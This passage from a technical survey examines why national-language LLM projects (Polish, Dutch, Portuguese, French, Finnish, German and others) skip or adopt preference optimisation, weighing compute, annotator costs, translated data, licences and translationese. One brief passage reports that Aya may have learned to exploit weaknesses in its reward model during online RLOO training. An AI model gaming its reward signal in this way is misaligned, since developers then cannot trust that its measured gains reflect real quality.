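On a German version of MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, Phoenix averaged 5.8. It did well at role play (7.9) and the humanities (7.8) and badly at mathematics (3.3) and programming (2.5). It beat LAION's own 7B chat model on three German multiple-choice tests, by 5 points on choosing the right continuation of a text, 6 on school science questions and less than 1 on general knowledge. The two models also had different SFT data, so the gains can't be credited to DPO alone. But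 Phoenix does show that a small public institution with one eight-GPU machine could complete preference optimisation on a model as large as those many national projects released.

Vanroy needed even less compute for preference optimisation. Fietje, released in April 2024, is a 2.7B English model from Microsoft that Vanroy trained further on 28 billion tokens of Dutch. That training took about two weeks on 16 A100s, although a configuration error made it slower than necessary. DPO took nine hours on a single GPU, which added less than 0.2 per cent to the compute. Vanroy had to repeat the run because $\beta$, which sets how strongly DPO penalises drift from the starting model, was hard to choose, and bad values made the model hallucinate or forget what it had learned. But even twenty attempts would have taken only 180 GPU-hours, less than half the compute used for SFT.

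### Where computing power still matters

Online methods take much more compute than offline ones. Cheng and colleagues used both, and their 8B model needed 14 GPU-hours for DPO, which is offline, and 441 for online reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. For the 30B model, the figures were 115 and 1,256. They had continued the pretraining of existing Qwen models on only 784 million tokens, which took 103 hours on Google's TPU chips for the 8B model and 199 for the 30B. In a project like this, the online stage takes more compute than the pretraining, so pretraining no longer uses up the budget and preference training is expensive again.

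SFT on a small amount of Cantonese reasoning data had damaged the models, which often skipped their reasoning or cut it short and scored worse on tests. DPO restored the format of the reasoning but only part of the lost performance. The money paid for an online stage that rewarded correct answers reasoned in Cantonese and written in Traditional characters, and this stage brought the 30B model back to within 1.2 points of its score before SFT. A team that needs this kind of result, or that prefers online training because it wants fluent text, as one Norwegian group did, can still cite a lack of computing power.

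Online training can still fit a small compute budget. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai designed their Thai recipe for a team with one eight-GPU machine for less than a week, which is at most 1,344 H100-hours. On-policy distillation needs a teacher model throughout training, so they moved whichever model was idle from GPU memory to system memory. Their 8B model took about two days on eight H100s, or roughly 380 GPU-hours. DPO on ready-made pairs would probably have taken fewer GPU-hours, so they are unlikely to have avoided it for lack of GPU time.

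A team that adapts someone else's model can get some of the benefits of post-training without using any GPU time. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the weights of Qwen's base model from those of its chat model and added the difference to their own Cantonese base model, which could then follow instructions. The merge also introduced unwanted habits, and the 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese characters.

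Fixed allocations can also cause trouble when they end. The Japanese supercomputer ABCI 2.0 shut down at the end of October 2024, just after the Swallow team had released the first version of its 70B model based on Llama 3.1. The closure prevented the team from completing version 0.2 of that model, although the 8B model was updated in November. On 23 December, the team wrote that it had still not been able to develop new versions of the 70B model and hoped for another opportunity.

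One week later the Swallow team released a new 70B chat model after all. It had applied SFT with better conversation data to the existing base model from October, which raised the score on the Japanese MT-Bench from 0.65 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closure had stopped further pretraining of the 70B model but not fine-tuning. Preference training at this size is also feasible, since the project on regulatory documents trained a 72B model on 10,000 pairs in three days on eight A100s. The Swallow team gave the closure as the reason for the missing base model, but never as the reason for the lack of a preference stage.

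Preference optimisation needs little compute, but a project can still run out of time for it. It comes last, so hardware failures and queueing delays during pretraining reduce the time available. A team with ten days left may have plenty of GPU-hours but nobody free to use them.

It therefore matters whether "limited resources" means GPUs or people. At an assumed price of 3 euros per H100-hour, the 41 hours of the worked estimate cost about 120 euros, probably less than a day of an engineer's time. Someone has to choose the pairs, test several values of $\beta$, check whether the model has become worse at something else and, if so, start again. Simplício and colleagues had to change their mixture of pairs when the first version made the model worse at mathematics. Public code has made the routine work easier. Vanroy relied on the Alignment Handbook, a collection of ready-made training recipes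 from the company Hugging Face, as did Uhlig and colleagues. Online methods require more engineering. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai wrote their own training framework because, in the standard ones, passing the teacher's output between processes could take longer than generating the answers.

Around the start of 2024, a shortage of GPUs stopped being a convincing reason to skip or postpone offline preference optimisation, at least for a team that had already pretrained or fine-tuned a model of the same size. A shortage of staff remained a good reason, and algorithms that needed less compute did little to relieve it. These algorithms also couldn't supply the judgements that DPO learns from. A Finnish team, for example, had computing power to spare but hardly any such data in Finnish.

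## Too few native speakers to judge responses

Collecting the data for RLHF or DPO was "beyond our resources in terms of time and human labor", wrote Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*. Few national projects have explained the missing stage so directly. Behind the sentence lies a broader argument about human judgement:

1. Preference pairs should record what people who know the language and its culture consider a good answer.
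2. Such people are few, or their time costs more than the project can pay.
3. Nothing cheaper can take their place.
4. The preference stage therefore has to wait.

Gouvert and colleagues complain of too little time and labour, not of too few French speakers. French has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a literal shortage would be hard to believe. They are now working with more partners, under a new research grant, on versions of Lucie that will go through preference optimisation. That plan makes sense only if they lacked paid labour. Their explanation is easy to believe, even though they published it after users had mocked Lucie, because the paper credits a single person as principal contributor to instruction tuning.

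A Hindi project in a similar position did not explain why it stopped at SFT. *Airavata* (Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat model from AI4Bharat, a research centre at IIT Madras. The paper cites limited resources, but only to explain why the team tested the model on translated English benchmarks. A lack of judgements is an unlikely reason for stopping at SFT, because the team already had some. They took 5,000 conversations from a set of human preferences published by Anthropic, kept only the preferred answers, and translated them into Hindi as SFT examples. If they had also translated the rejected answers, they could have made up to 5,000 preference pairs. Those pairs would have reflected the taste of English-speaking judges, as the answers they used already did.

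### Human judges in Poland and Saudi Arabia

Two state-backed projects did find people to judge answers. One was PLLuM, a family of Polish models built by six research institutions with money from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe in *PLLuM* how they collected preferences. Thirty-three annotators from the institutions wrote most of the prompts, and several open models answered them. In the main task, an annotator ranked four answers to one prompt, looking first at correctness and helpfulness. If all four were bad, the annotator wrote a better one. In another task, annotators rated single answers from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including whether the Polish was correct and natural.

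About 40 per cent of the judges already worked for the project. The consortium hired the rest through a contractor after a competitive procurement, and 70 people applied. Every judge first had to rate and rank 100 samples that experts had already labelled, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue.

The judging began in September 2024, and by 22 October the team had a version with 57,374 pairs. (The paper's abstract gives the size of the whole preference dataset as 100,000.) Ranking made this speed possible because four ranked answers give six pairs, and adding a handwritten answer gives ten. The 8,757 rankings produced 55,067 pairs, whereas 10,242 ratings produced only 2,307. However, pairs from the same ranking overlap, so a model learns less from them than from the same number of separate judgements.

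If we assume that a ranking took ten minutes and a rating five, the judging took

$$8{,}757 \times \tfrac{10}{60} + 10{,}242 \times \tfrac{5}{60} \approx 2{,}313 \text{ hours.}$$

At an assumed 25 euros an hour, that comes to about 58,000 euros, not counting writing prompts or training and supervising the judges. The GPU time in the earlier estimate, which covered 50,000 pairs, cost about 120 euros, so human judgement can cost hundreds of times as much as the computation.

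The Saudi Data and AI Authority built several preference pairs from each answer that people checked. For the Arabic and English models in *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2025), the team took prompts from early testers and added others on subjects such as Middle Eastern culture, religion and human rights. People checked the preferred answer to each prompt and edited it where necessary. The rejected answer came from the model in training or a similar one, and nobody verified that it was worse. This produced 25,854 pairs. The team then had the model write ten more answers to each prompt, with varying degrees of randomness, and treated these as rejected too. After filtering, it had 245,000 pairs.

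One human check thus covered nine or ten pairs. Some rejected answers may have been as good as the preferred one, though Bari and colleagues expected this to be rare because they had taken care over the preferred answers. They deliberately chose a smaller, human-checked collection over large-scale AI feedback. Their main results compare finished ALLaM models with those of other developers, so it is unclear how much the human judgements contributed.

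Even a small language can have enough judges. The Basque team collected preferences in a language with roughly a million speakers, while Polish has around 40 million and Arabic several hundred million. For most national languages, then, the problem is money, recruitment and supervision, which is close to what Gouvert and colleagues wrote. That problem can still prevent a lone researcher, or a project whose grant doesn't cover annotators, from collecting preferences. Whether such a team had to wait depends on how well the substitutes work.

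### Borrowing judgements from English

A team without native judges can use human preferences about English answers directly, translate them, or generate new ones with a model or a grammar parser. Early results were discouraging. In 2023, the Okapi project trained a separate model for each of 26 languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Okapi team translated English prompts, had its own models answer them, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) counts 42,000 resulting comparisons per language.

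Translating answers back into English hides mistakes that a native speaker would notice. Suppose one Catalan answer contains *això no té sentit* ("that makes no sense") and another contains *això no fa sentit*, a literal translation of the English idiom. Both translate to "that makes no sense", so a ranking based on the translations can't reflect which Catalan is better.

Zosa and colleagues summarise Okapi's preference stage as improving only slightly on SFT. Dang and colleagues point out that later multilingual models without preference training outperformed Okapi's. That comparison is weak evidence against the preference stage, because the later models also differed in pretraining and SFT. But a team that read this literature in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that preference optimisation brought little benefit outside English.

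Dang and colleagues, at Cohere and its research lab, suspected that the translated data was to blame. They started from Aya 23 8B, a chat model for 23 languages that had gone through SFT but no preference training. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts and collected two answers to each. One Cohere model answered in English, and they translated its answer. Another model, with better multilingual skills, answered directly in the target language. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91 per cent of the time. Training on these pairs therefore pushed Aya away from translationese, although no native speaker had marked any. It also taught Aya other things, since the direct answers came from the more capable model.

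The team trained Aya with DPO and with RLOO, an online reinforcement-learning method that is simpler than PPO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each new version's answers with the original Aya's. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Preference data | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, languages not in the data | RLOO, languages not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
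| English, 50,000 prompts | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 4.7 | 18.6 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 9.9 | 16.0 | – | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 11.2 | 16.4 | – | – |

Training on English preferences helped other languages, but with DPO the margin was only two points. By this measure, a small team had little to gain from replacing native judges with DPO on English pairs. Online training transferred much better, especially when it used five languages, but a team that chose it to avoid paying judges needed much more computing power. A single run could take five days on eight H100s, or 960 GPU-hours.

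Zosa and colleagues asked a similar question in the Finnish experiment mentioned earlier, which used only DPO. They used the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, an English collection of scored answers, to make 7,221 preference pairs. Poro 34B, the model they wanted to improve, translated the pairs into Finnish, and 6,037 remained after cleaning. They then trained the same SFT model on the English pairs, the Finnish pairs or both.

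| Training | Number of pairs | Accuracy in Finnish, % | Accuracy in English, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 34.48 | 39.97 |
| DPO on English pairs | 7,221 | 36.65 | 43.55 |
| DPO on Finnish pairs | 6,037 | 36.01 | 41.76 |
| DPO on both | 13,258 | 37.80 | 44.69 |

Accuracy again means the share of explicit instructions that the model followed. The English pairs improved the Finnish score slightly more than the Finnish pairs did. The percentages fit a test with 783 instructions, so this difference is about five instructions and may well be chance. The model trained on both sets of pairs followed about 26 more instructions than the SFT model, but it had roughly twice as many pairs as either single-language model, so the amount of data may have mattered more than the mixture of languages.

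The study makes it plausible that a team can gain something from DPO without native judges, though the test doesn't measure the quality of the Finnish. The share of answers in Finnish stayed at about 95 per cent after DPO. Zosa and colleagues think this may be because the two answers in each pair were always in the same language. If so, a team could add pairs that rank a Finnish answer above an English one, which would not require a native judge.

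For Polish, Kocoń and colleagues also began with machine-translated English preference data and had large open models correct it, but then people checked the results. These reviewers kept only about 5 per cent, rejecting the rest because the meaning had shifted or the wording showed signs of translation. In Finland, 84 per cent of the pairs had survived cleaning. The two teams used different data and translation systems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that many translated pairs contain faults that only a careful native reader would reject.

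*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* describes a newer method that would require far fewer judgements. A model is first trained on preferences in several languages with plenty of data, so that it can adapt quickly to another language. Each training stage in the new language then uses 100 or more examples. One native speaker could compare 100 pairs of answers in a day or two. However, in the experiments with Okapi's data, ChatGPT made the comparisons and reward models judged the outcome, so it remains uncertain how much 100 human judgements would achieve.

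### Letting models choose the better answer

Dutch has about 24 million speakers but no large preference dataset of its own, as Vanroy noted when presenting Fietje. For an earlier model, described in *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024), Vanroy created preference data without judging any answers. GPT-4 translated English prompts into Dutch, then GPT-4 and an existing Dutch chat model, GEITje 7B Chat, each answered them. Vanroy always treated GPT-4's answer as the preferred one. This produced 48,228 training pairs, and DPO took about 11 hours on eight A100s.

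Always treating GPT-4's answer as the preferred one works if that answer is nearly always better. When the smaller model writes better Dutch, DPO trains against the better wording. Vanroy later released an improved dataset, used in part to train Fietje, for which GPT-4 rated both answers on helpfulness, conciseness and the quality of their Dutch. However, GPT-4 was rating its own answers against another model's, and ties were settled in its favour.

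Human raters found Airavata's Hindi more natural than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 followed instructions much better. So if Gala and colleagues had used Vanroy's original rule, DPO might have made Airavata more helpful but its Hindi less natural. They warn that their evidence is limited because they used only 50 prompts and one rater per answer.

GEITje 7B Ultra's base model averaged 35.22 on seven Dutch tests before any chat training. The average fell to 31.65 after SFT and rose to 35.37 after DPO, so DPO roughly reversed the drop. Half of the gain from DPO came from one test of common sense. The result is respectable for a method that needed no human labels, but Vanroy stresses that the tests don't measure whether a model writes fluent Dutch.

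Two years later, Simplício and colleagues tried a more elaborate approach for Portugal's AMALIA model. Their SFT model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Training on these pairs improved overall performance but weakened mathematics and instruction-following. The team suspects that ArmoRM gave higher scores to answers that didn't strictly follow the task. For example, if a prompt asks for exactly three sentences, a richer answer with five might score higher.

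To repair the damage, they changed the data in several ways:

- For prompts based on invented personas, they treated the answer already in their dataset as preferred and one from AMALIA's SFT model as rejected.
- For mathematics, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones.
- Some skills specific to Portuguese had also declined, so they added data from the Portuguese persona sets, again with the small Qwen model supplying the rejected answers.
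- They added public preference sets for general skills, mathematics, complex instructions and safety, as well as a safety set that reflected Portuguese culture.

The final mixture contained 478,000 pairs. For many of them, nobody and nothing had compared the two answers; the team simply assumed that the larger model had written the better one. The results were good but uneven:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
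|---|---|---|
| Portuguese school exams, multiple choice | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Portuguese school exams, open questions | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Knowledge of European Portuguese (ALBA) | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| European rather than Brazilian usage in conversation | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| Choosing the European word to complete a sentence | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| Following explicit instructions | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| School mathematics | 58.8 | 52.4 |
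| Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.3 | 47.3 |

After the repairs, instruction-following was better than it had been after SFT, but mathematics and reasoning were still worse. The decline on the sentence-completion test amounts to three sentences, as the test has only 70. It checks, for example, whether a model fills a gap with *comboios*, the European Portuguese word for trains, or the Brazilian *trem*. DPO also cut the share of unsafe or controversial answers by more than half on three safety tests, from 1.9 to 0.8 per cent on one of them.

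AMALIA is strong evidence that a national project can benefit from preference optimisation without paying native speakers to rank thousands of answers. It appeared in 2026, but some of the ways to avoid this ranking were available much earlier. When Gouvert and colleagues cited a lack of human labour in early 2025, Vanroy had already trained two Dutch models on preference data that required none. A team might still have refused to use GPT-4's answers because of restrictions on model-written data, but that objection is separate from a shortage of native speakers.

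Reward models become less reliable as online training optimises harder against them. In Dang and colleagues' largest RLOO run, which used 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, performance dropped sharply after half a pass through the data. They think Aya may have learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Such weaknesses are probably more common in languages with less data, which are the languages national projects are especially likely to work in.

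### Local norms and local dangers

Translated preference data can teach a model that a complete, polite explanation of how to appeal a parking fine is better than a curt one. But if both answers describe American procedure, neither is much use to someone in Kraków. A native judge would reject both and could write a correct answer, as PLLuM's annotators did when all four answers were bad.

The studies of cross-language transfer provide little evidence about such cases. Dang and colleagues tested open-ended answers to prompts from a collection whose compilers avoided questions tied to a particular culture or place. The Finnish test mostly checks formal requirements. A model could do well on both and still be unable to discuss why people in India consider it good conduct to touch their elders' feet and not argue with them, which is one of Airavata's example questions.

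Kocoń and colleagues made local questions a large part of their data. Their prompts covered Polish government services, stereotypes, and disputes over history, economics and international relations. About 10,000 examples were controversial or sensitive, and only specially trained staff at NASK, one of the six institutions, handled them. Outside annotators received neutral prompts, which spared them disturbing material and left the difficult cases to people with more knowledge of law and ethics. English datasets provided some raw material, but the team had to adapt the prompts to Polish circumstances.

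Safety data raises the same problem. Simplício and colleagues trained AMALIA on some examples that reflected Portuguese culture, but two of their three safety tests were machine-translated from English and the third was a general multilingual set. The fall in unsafe answers is therefore good evidence that AMALIA handles familiar dangers better, such as requests for help with a crime, but weaker evidence that it does so for insults or political provocations that only a Portuguese reader would recognise.

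Native judges can give a project local knowledge, but they don't make questions about religion, national history or human rights neutral, and the project still has to decide whose views count. Even InstructGPT's screened labellers often disagreed, and people are likely to disagree more about religion or national history. When a government authority decides which answers about human rights its model should prefer, its staff aren't representative of Arabic speakers just because they speak Arabic.

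### Who checks the finished model?

A team without native speakers also struggles to tell whether preference optimisation worked. The usual chat tests, MT-Bench and IFEval, were in English, so Zosa and colleagues had to have IFEval translated into Finnish. A multilingual version of IFEval appeared while they were revising their paper, but it didn't include Finnish. They hoped to develop a test of open-ended Finnish conversation later.

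Vanroy found similar gaps in Dutch, where most tests are translations or ask a model to pick from a list. Mistral 7B, the mostly English model on which GEITje is based, averaged 39.10 on the seven Dutch tests and beat every version of GEITje, although Vanroy considers Mistral's Dutch far less usable in an assistant. A team that relied on the averages would have concluded that further training on Dutch text was a mistake.

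Using a strong model as judge solves only part of the problem. Dang and colleagues report that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 87.3 per cent of comparisons across the 23 languages. This is reassuring if GPT-4 Turbo judges these languages well, but the two models could also agree because they miss the same mistakes, so someone who knows the language has to check at least a sample.

The AMALIA team used its native speakers mainly to prepare and check an automatic evaluation. Language experts wrote the 800 questions in ALBA and gave 30 of them three reference answers of different quality, so that the team could compare an automatic judge with human opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the models' answers. The team also used official school exams, which already had questions and marking criteria written by Portuguese educators. A few experts could therefore make the evaluation more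 trustworthy without reading every answer.

Bari and colleagues relied more directly on people. They wrote 70 two-turn questions in Arabic and had three evaluators compare the answers of two models at each turn, with a fourth to break ties. That makes 140 comparisons for each pair of models. For $n$ comparisons with a result near 50 per cent, the usual margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}},$$

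or about 8 percentage points for 140 comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the number of prompts in the Airavata evaluation, it would be 14 points, too wide to detect any but a large improvement. A team needs about 385 comparisons to bring it down to 5 points.

At five minutes each, 385 comparisons take 32 hours and cost about 800 euros at the rate assumed earlier, or 2,400 euros with three judges per comparison. A project that can't afford a 58,000-euro training set may well be able to afford this evaluation. It could run DPO on borrowed or model-made pairs, ask a few native speakers to compare the result with the SFT model, and release whichever version they preferred, if the licences on the pairs allowed it.

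## Licences and the origin of preference data

A team that runs DPO without hiring annotators usually downloads its preference pairs. In most ready-made datasets, some of the answers were written, or the answers were ranked, by a commercial model whose provider restricts how others may use the output. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

Many national projects have promised to avoid this kind of data. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) presents GPT-NL, which the research organisation is developing for the Netherlands, as the first large Dutch model trained entirely on legally obtained data. Even if DPO costs little, a project that means to keep such a promise can't simply download GPT-4's answers.

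Zosa and colleagues make a fair complaint that models with restrictive licences generated most of the available data, which makes post-training in a small language even harder for commercial developers. But they still ran DPO on their Finnish model. Licences affected which data some of the projects in this section used and how others released their chat models, but none named licences as its reason for leaving out preference optimisation.

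### How HelpSteer2 became Finnish

Zosa and colleagues chose HelpSteer2, an English dataset from NVIDIA, because its licence allows commercial use. They later learned from the report on the open model Tülu 3 that some of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. They call the legal provenance of these prompts questionable.

| Step | Who did it | Terms that matter |
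|---|---|---|
| Writing the requests | ChatGPT users, at least in part | Whether those users allowed the reuse is unclear |
| Writing the answers | Language models | The licence of each model |
| Scoring the answers | Human annotators | NVIDIA's licence on the dataset |
| Forming pairs from the scores | Zosa and colleagues | No new terms |
| Translating into Finnish | Their own model, Poro 34B | No new terms from an outside company |

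A publisher can license only the rights it holds. If a ShareGPT user never agreed to let others reuse a prompt, NVIDIA's licence can't provide that permission, and neither can translating the prompt into Finnish. A team can easily write replacement prompts, but the old answers and scores won't fit them, so it has to redo every later step.

Despite the doubt about the data's origin, Zosa and colleagues released their Finnish model and datasets under open licences and disclosed the problem in a footnote. A company that wants certainty about its data would have to check more than the licence on the download page, although a questionable origin does not prove a violation.

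### ChocoLlama's restricted chat models

The Dutch preference pairs behind *ChocoLlama*, which Vanroy had made with GPT-4 for GEITje 7B Ultra, depended much more on a commercial model. Because GPT-4 had helped to create the fine-tuning data, the ChocoLlama team ruled out commercial use of its chat models, which were only meant to demonstrate what the base models could do. It released the base models under a permissive licence and advised users to fine-tune them on Dutch data suited to their own purpose.

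This was a cautious reading of the terms. OpenAI's restriction concerns competing models rather than commercial use as such, and it is less clear whether the restriction binds a team that only downloaded the answers from someone else.

Leaving out DPO would not have made ChocoLlama's chat models commercially usable, because the team had already used GPT-4's text for SFT. Licences are a good reason to skip preference optimisation only if the project has also kept text from restricted models out of its SFT data.

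The restricted data didn't give Dutch users a clearly better assistant either. With GPT-4o as judge, the best ChocoLlama based on Llama 2 won 66 per cent of 56 comparisons with Meta's own Llama 2 chat model and lost 4 per cent. The version based on Llama 3 won 16 per cent against Meta's Llama 3 chat model and lost 48 per cent. The team suspects Meta's post-training was better.

### Lucie with and without ChatGPT's answers

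Gouvert and colleagues wanted Lucie to depend as little as possible on less open models, but they found that ChatGPT, Llama and similar models had generated most large instruction datasets. They therefore released two chat models. They trained Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data on examples written by people or made by filling templates with data from existing datasets, and Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 mostly on model-written examples.

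| | Human-data | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 214,512 | 1,384,420 |
| Model-written examples | None intended | 1,278,504 |
| Examples in French | 24,756 | 85,187 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | About the same as the base model | Nearly 20 points higher |
| Multilingual tests | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |
| Length of text it can search reliably | 32,000 tokens | 22,000 tokens |

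In French, the human-data version did almost as well as v1.1, with slightly lower scores on some tests that require written answers. Its weakness in mathematics may have little to do with who wrote the data, because the v1.1 mixture was more than six times as large and included almost 200,000 mathematics problems that the human mixture lacked. Gouvert and colleagues think v1.1 handles long texts less well because of the extra training on short ones.

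Even the human mixture included machine translations of human-written examples, and it may have included some model-written answers. The team removed answers that contained names such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Mistral", but this filter would miss answers in which a model didn't name itself. Gouvert and colleagues call their dividing line imperfect.

Both versions had only SFT, so the comparison doesn't show how much a similar rule would weaken preference optimisation. Suitable preference data did exist, however. The human mixture contained 38,337 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Volunteers also ranked alternative replies to the same message, and these rankings can be turned into preference pairs. Only 1,223 of Lucie's OpenAssistant examples were in French, so a French preference set from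 this source would have been small, but an English one was available without using ChatGPT. This fits the explanation that Gouvert and colleagues gave, which was a lack of time and labour, not licences.

### GPT-NL's rules and its stated reason

GPT-NL has stricter rules than any of these projects. In *System Architecture Document*, De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) limit the SFT data to datasets with approved licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and exclude datasets generated by a language model. They also checked what each dataset was built on. e-SNLI, a collection of explained inferences, has the permissive MIT licence, but they rejected it because the older dataset it builds on requires anyone who adapts it to share the result on the same terms. They also rejected QuAC because two websites listed different licences for it.

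These rules explain the choice of SFT data. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues attribute the missing preference stage instead to limited datasets, compute and time, and say they would do only SFT "for now". TNO's *GPT-NL* (2026), a slide presentation, likewise lists preference tuning as the second of three post-training stages and says the team concentrated on the first in 2025.

The rules on provenance may still have contributed to the shortage of datasets, though the project never named them as a cause. They would have excluded Vanroy's Dutch preference pairs, which contain GPT-4's answers. People close to the project must have known about those pairs, because Vanroy co-wrote *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), which describes the project's permissively licensed pretraining data. But the rules did not exclude OpenAssistant, which supplied 25,224 of the English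 examples the team considered for SFT.

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues left safety off their list of priorities for SFT because they had no data for it and thought preference tuning might suit it better.

### Teuken-7B's two licences

Germany's Teuken-7B came from OpenGPT-X, a project that received about 14 million euros from the economics ministry. OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* describes supervised fine-tuning in detail but includes no preference stage and no explanation for its absence, so it can't count as evidence that licences kept the team from preference optimisation.

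The project released two versions of its 0.4 chat model, one licensed for research and the other, under Apache 2.0, also for companies. Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*, a web page from one of the two institutes that led the project, reports that the research version scores one to two per cent higher on benchmarks. It gives no reason, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of commercially usable data. The later version 0.6 performs better but is for non-commercial use only, and Fraunhofer IAIS doesn't explain that restriction either.

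The commercial version of Teuken also shows that the licence a team finds for a dataset can depend on how far it checks. The model's card lists ShareGPT as Apache 2.0, the label on the copy that the team downloaded. ShareGPT conversations, including German versions, make up 80,973 of the 210,176 training examples, or 39 per cent. Zosa and colleagues had doubts about using even ShareGPT's prompts, whereas Teuken was also trained on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-NL's rules would have excluded those answers. All three teams cared about commercial use, but they had different standards for which data permits it.

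### Can open models replace the commercial ones?

A team no longer needs GPT-4 to make preference data. Models with permissive licences can write and judge answers, and the model in training can supply its own candidates. The AMALIA team made many of its Portuguese pairs this way. Teams had fewer alternatives in 2023 because there were fewer capable open models. Until Llama 3.1 appeared in July 2024, Meta's licence also forbade using Llama's output to improve other companies' models.

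GPT-NL could have done preference optimisation with data it already owned. Its annotators worked in pairs, one writing a Dutch request and the other an answer, and the team aimed for 15,000 examples. GPT-NL's own SFT model could have answered the same requests, with the human answer as the preferred one and the model's as the rejected one, so no text from an outside model would have been needed. By the earlier formula, DPO on these pairs would have taken about two H100-hours for a model of 26 billion parameters and answers of 500 tokens. Even thirty times that would be only a sixth of the roughly 384 GPU-hours that GPT-NL's SFT took. However, DPO might have taught the model to imitate superficial features of human writing, since nobody would have checked that each human answer was better.

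GPT-NL's promises seem to allow the model's own answers, since TNO Ventures' *GPT-NL* permits synthetic data that doesn't infringe intellectual property. The team also bought a licence for human-written questions and answers from the Dutch forum Goeievraag.nl, had a language model score about 62,000 of them on five criteria, and kept 19,778.

Using open models therefore removes almost all of the objection about contract terms, but a permissive licence on a model's weights doesn't document the judgements the model learned from. OpenGPT-X selected Teuken's English examples with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model under Apache 2.0 that had learned from rankings by GPT-4. Such a licence is enough for a project that promised only commercial usability, but not for one that promised to account for every source. TNO also wants to avoid depending on non-European providers, and many of the strongest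 open models are Chinese or American.

A project with such strict requirements can still ask people to compare its own model's answers. At five minutes each and 25 euros an hour, 15,000 comparisons would cost about 31,000 euros. GPT-NL had already paid annotators to write a similar number of requests and answers, which takes longer than choosing between two finished answers.

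## Fear of damaging the target language

Preference pairs with a clean licence may still be bad for a language, because most of them began as English. The answers are often translations, or the judge that chose between them worked best in English. A base model learns natural Icelandic or Finnish over months of pretraining on text by native speakers. A few hours of training on such pairs might make it drift towards English phrasing and could spoil what it had learned. If that is right, a project that exists to serve its language should stop at SFT.

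This fear is easier to find in research papers than in the projects' own explanations. The developers of Salamandra, EuroLLM, Lucie, Teuken and GPT-NL did not give it as their reason for leaving out preference optimisation. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) wrote that post-training for smaller languages needs to "shift away from such inherently flawed data", by which they meant machine-translated datasets. The work they cited as typical included the Arabic ALLaM and the Finnish Poro. But their solution was a different kind of preference optimisation, and Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, used DPO itself to address the problem. Neither group concluded that a project should skip the stage.

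Some projects went ahead with translated preference pairs. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a family of Hebrew models whose developers took an English set of nearly 300,000 pairs, translated half of it with their own base model and ran DPO on the mixture. They also used DPO to keep the model answering in the right language. After a long web-search result in English, for example, the model tended to continue in English even if the user had written in Hebrew. The developers sampled answers with an extra instruction to reply in Hebrew, deleted the instruction and added the results to the preference data.

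Replying in the wrong language is easy to measure, and Zosa and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the share of answers in Finnish. But a model that always replies in Finnish can still write Finnish that sounds like English, which language-identification software won't detect.

### Translationese in Swedish

Translationese, a concept the linguist Gellerstam introduced in 1986, can appear in grammatical sentences. The literal Swedish translation of "Let us take a look" is *Låt oss ta en titt*, but *Kom så kollar vi* ("Come, then we'll check") sounds more natural. Literal translation can also change the tone. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) includes "get well soon", which sounds like an order in Swedish when translated word for word.

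Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, measured what SFT on translated answers does to a model's taste in such matters. The test gives a model two versions of a sentence and calculates the perplexity of each,

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. Low perplexity means that the model finds the sentence likely, so the version with the lower value counts as the one it prefers. The sentence pairs came from a popular book about English influence on Swedish. Kunz kept only pairs in which both versions had the same number of tokens and the natural one was clearly better, which left 134 for the largest model.

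That model was a version of Llama 3 8B that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text. AI Sweden then used SFT to train it on English instructions that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish. The table shows how often the model preferred the better version; chance would be 50 per cent.

| Test | Before SFT, % | After SFT, % |
|---|---|---|
| Natural wording against translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 |
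| Swedish idioms against altered ones | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Correct against incorrect word choice | 90.2 | 87.5 |
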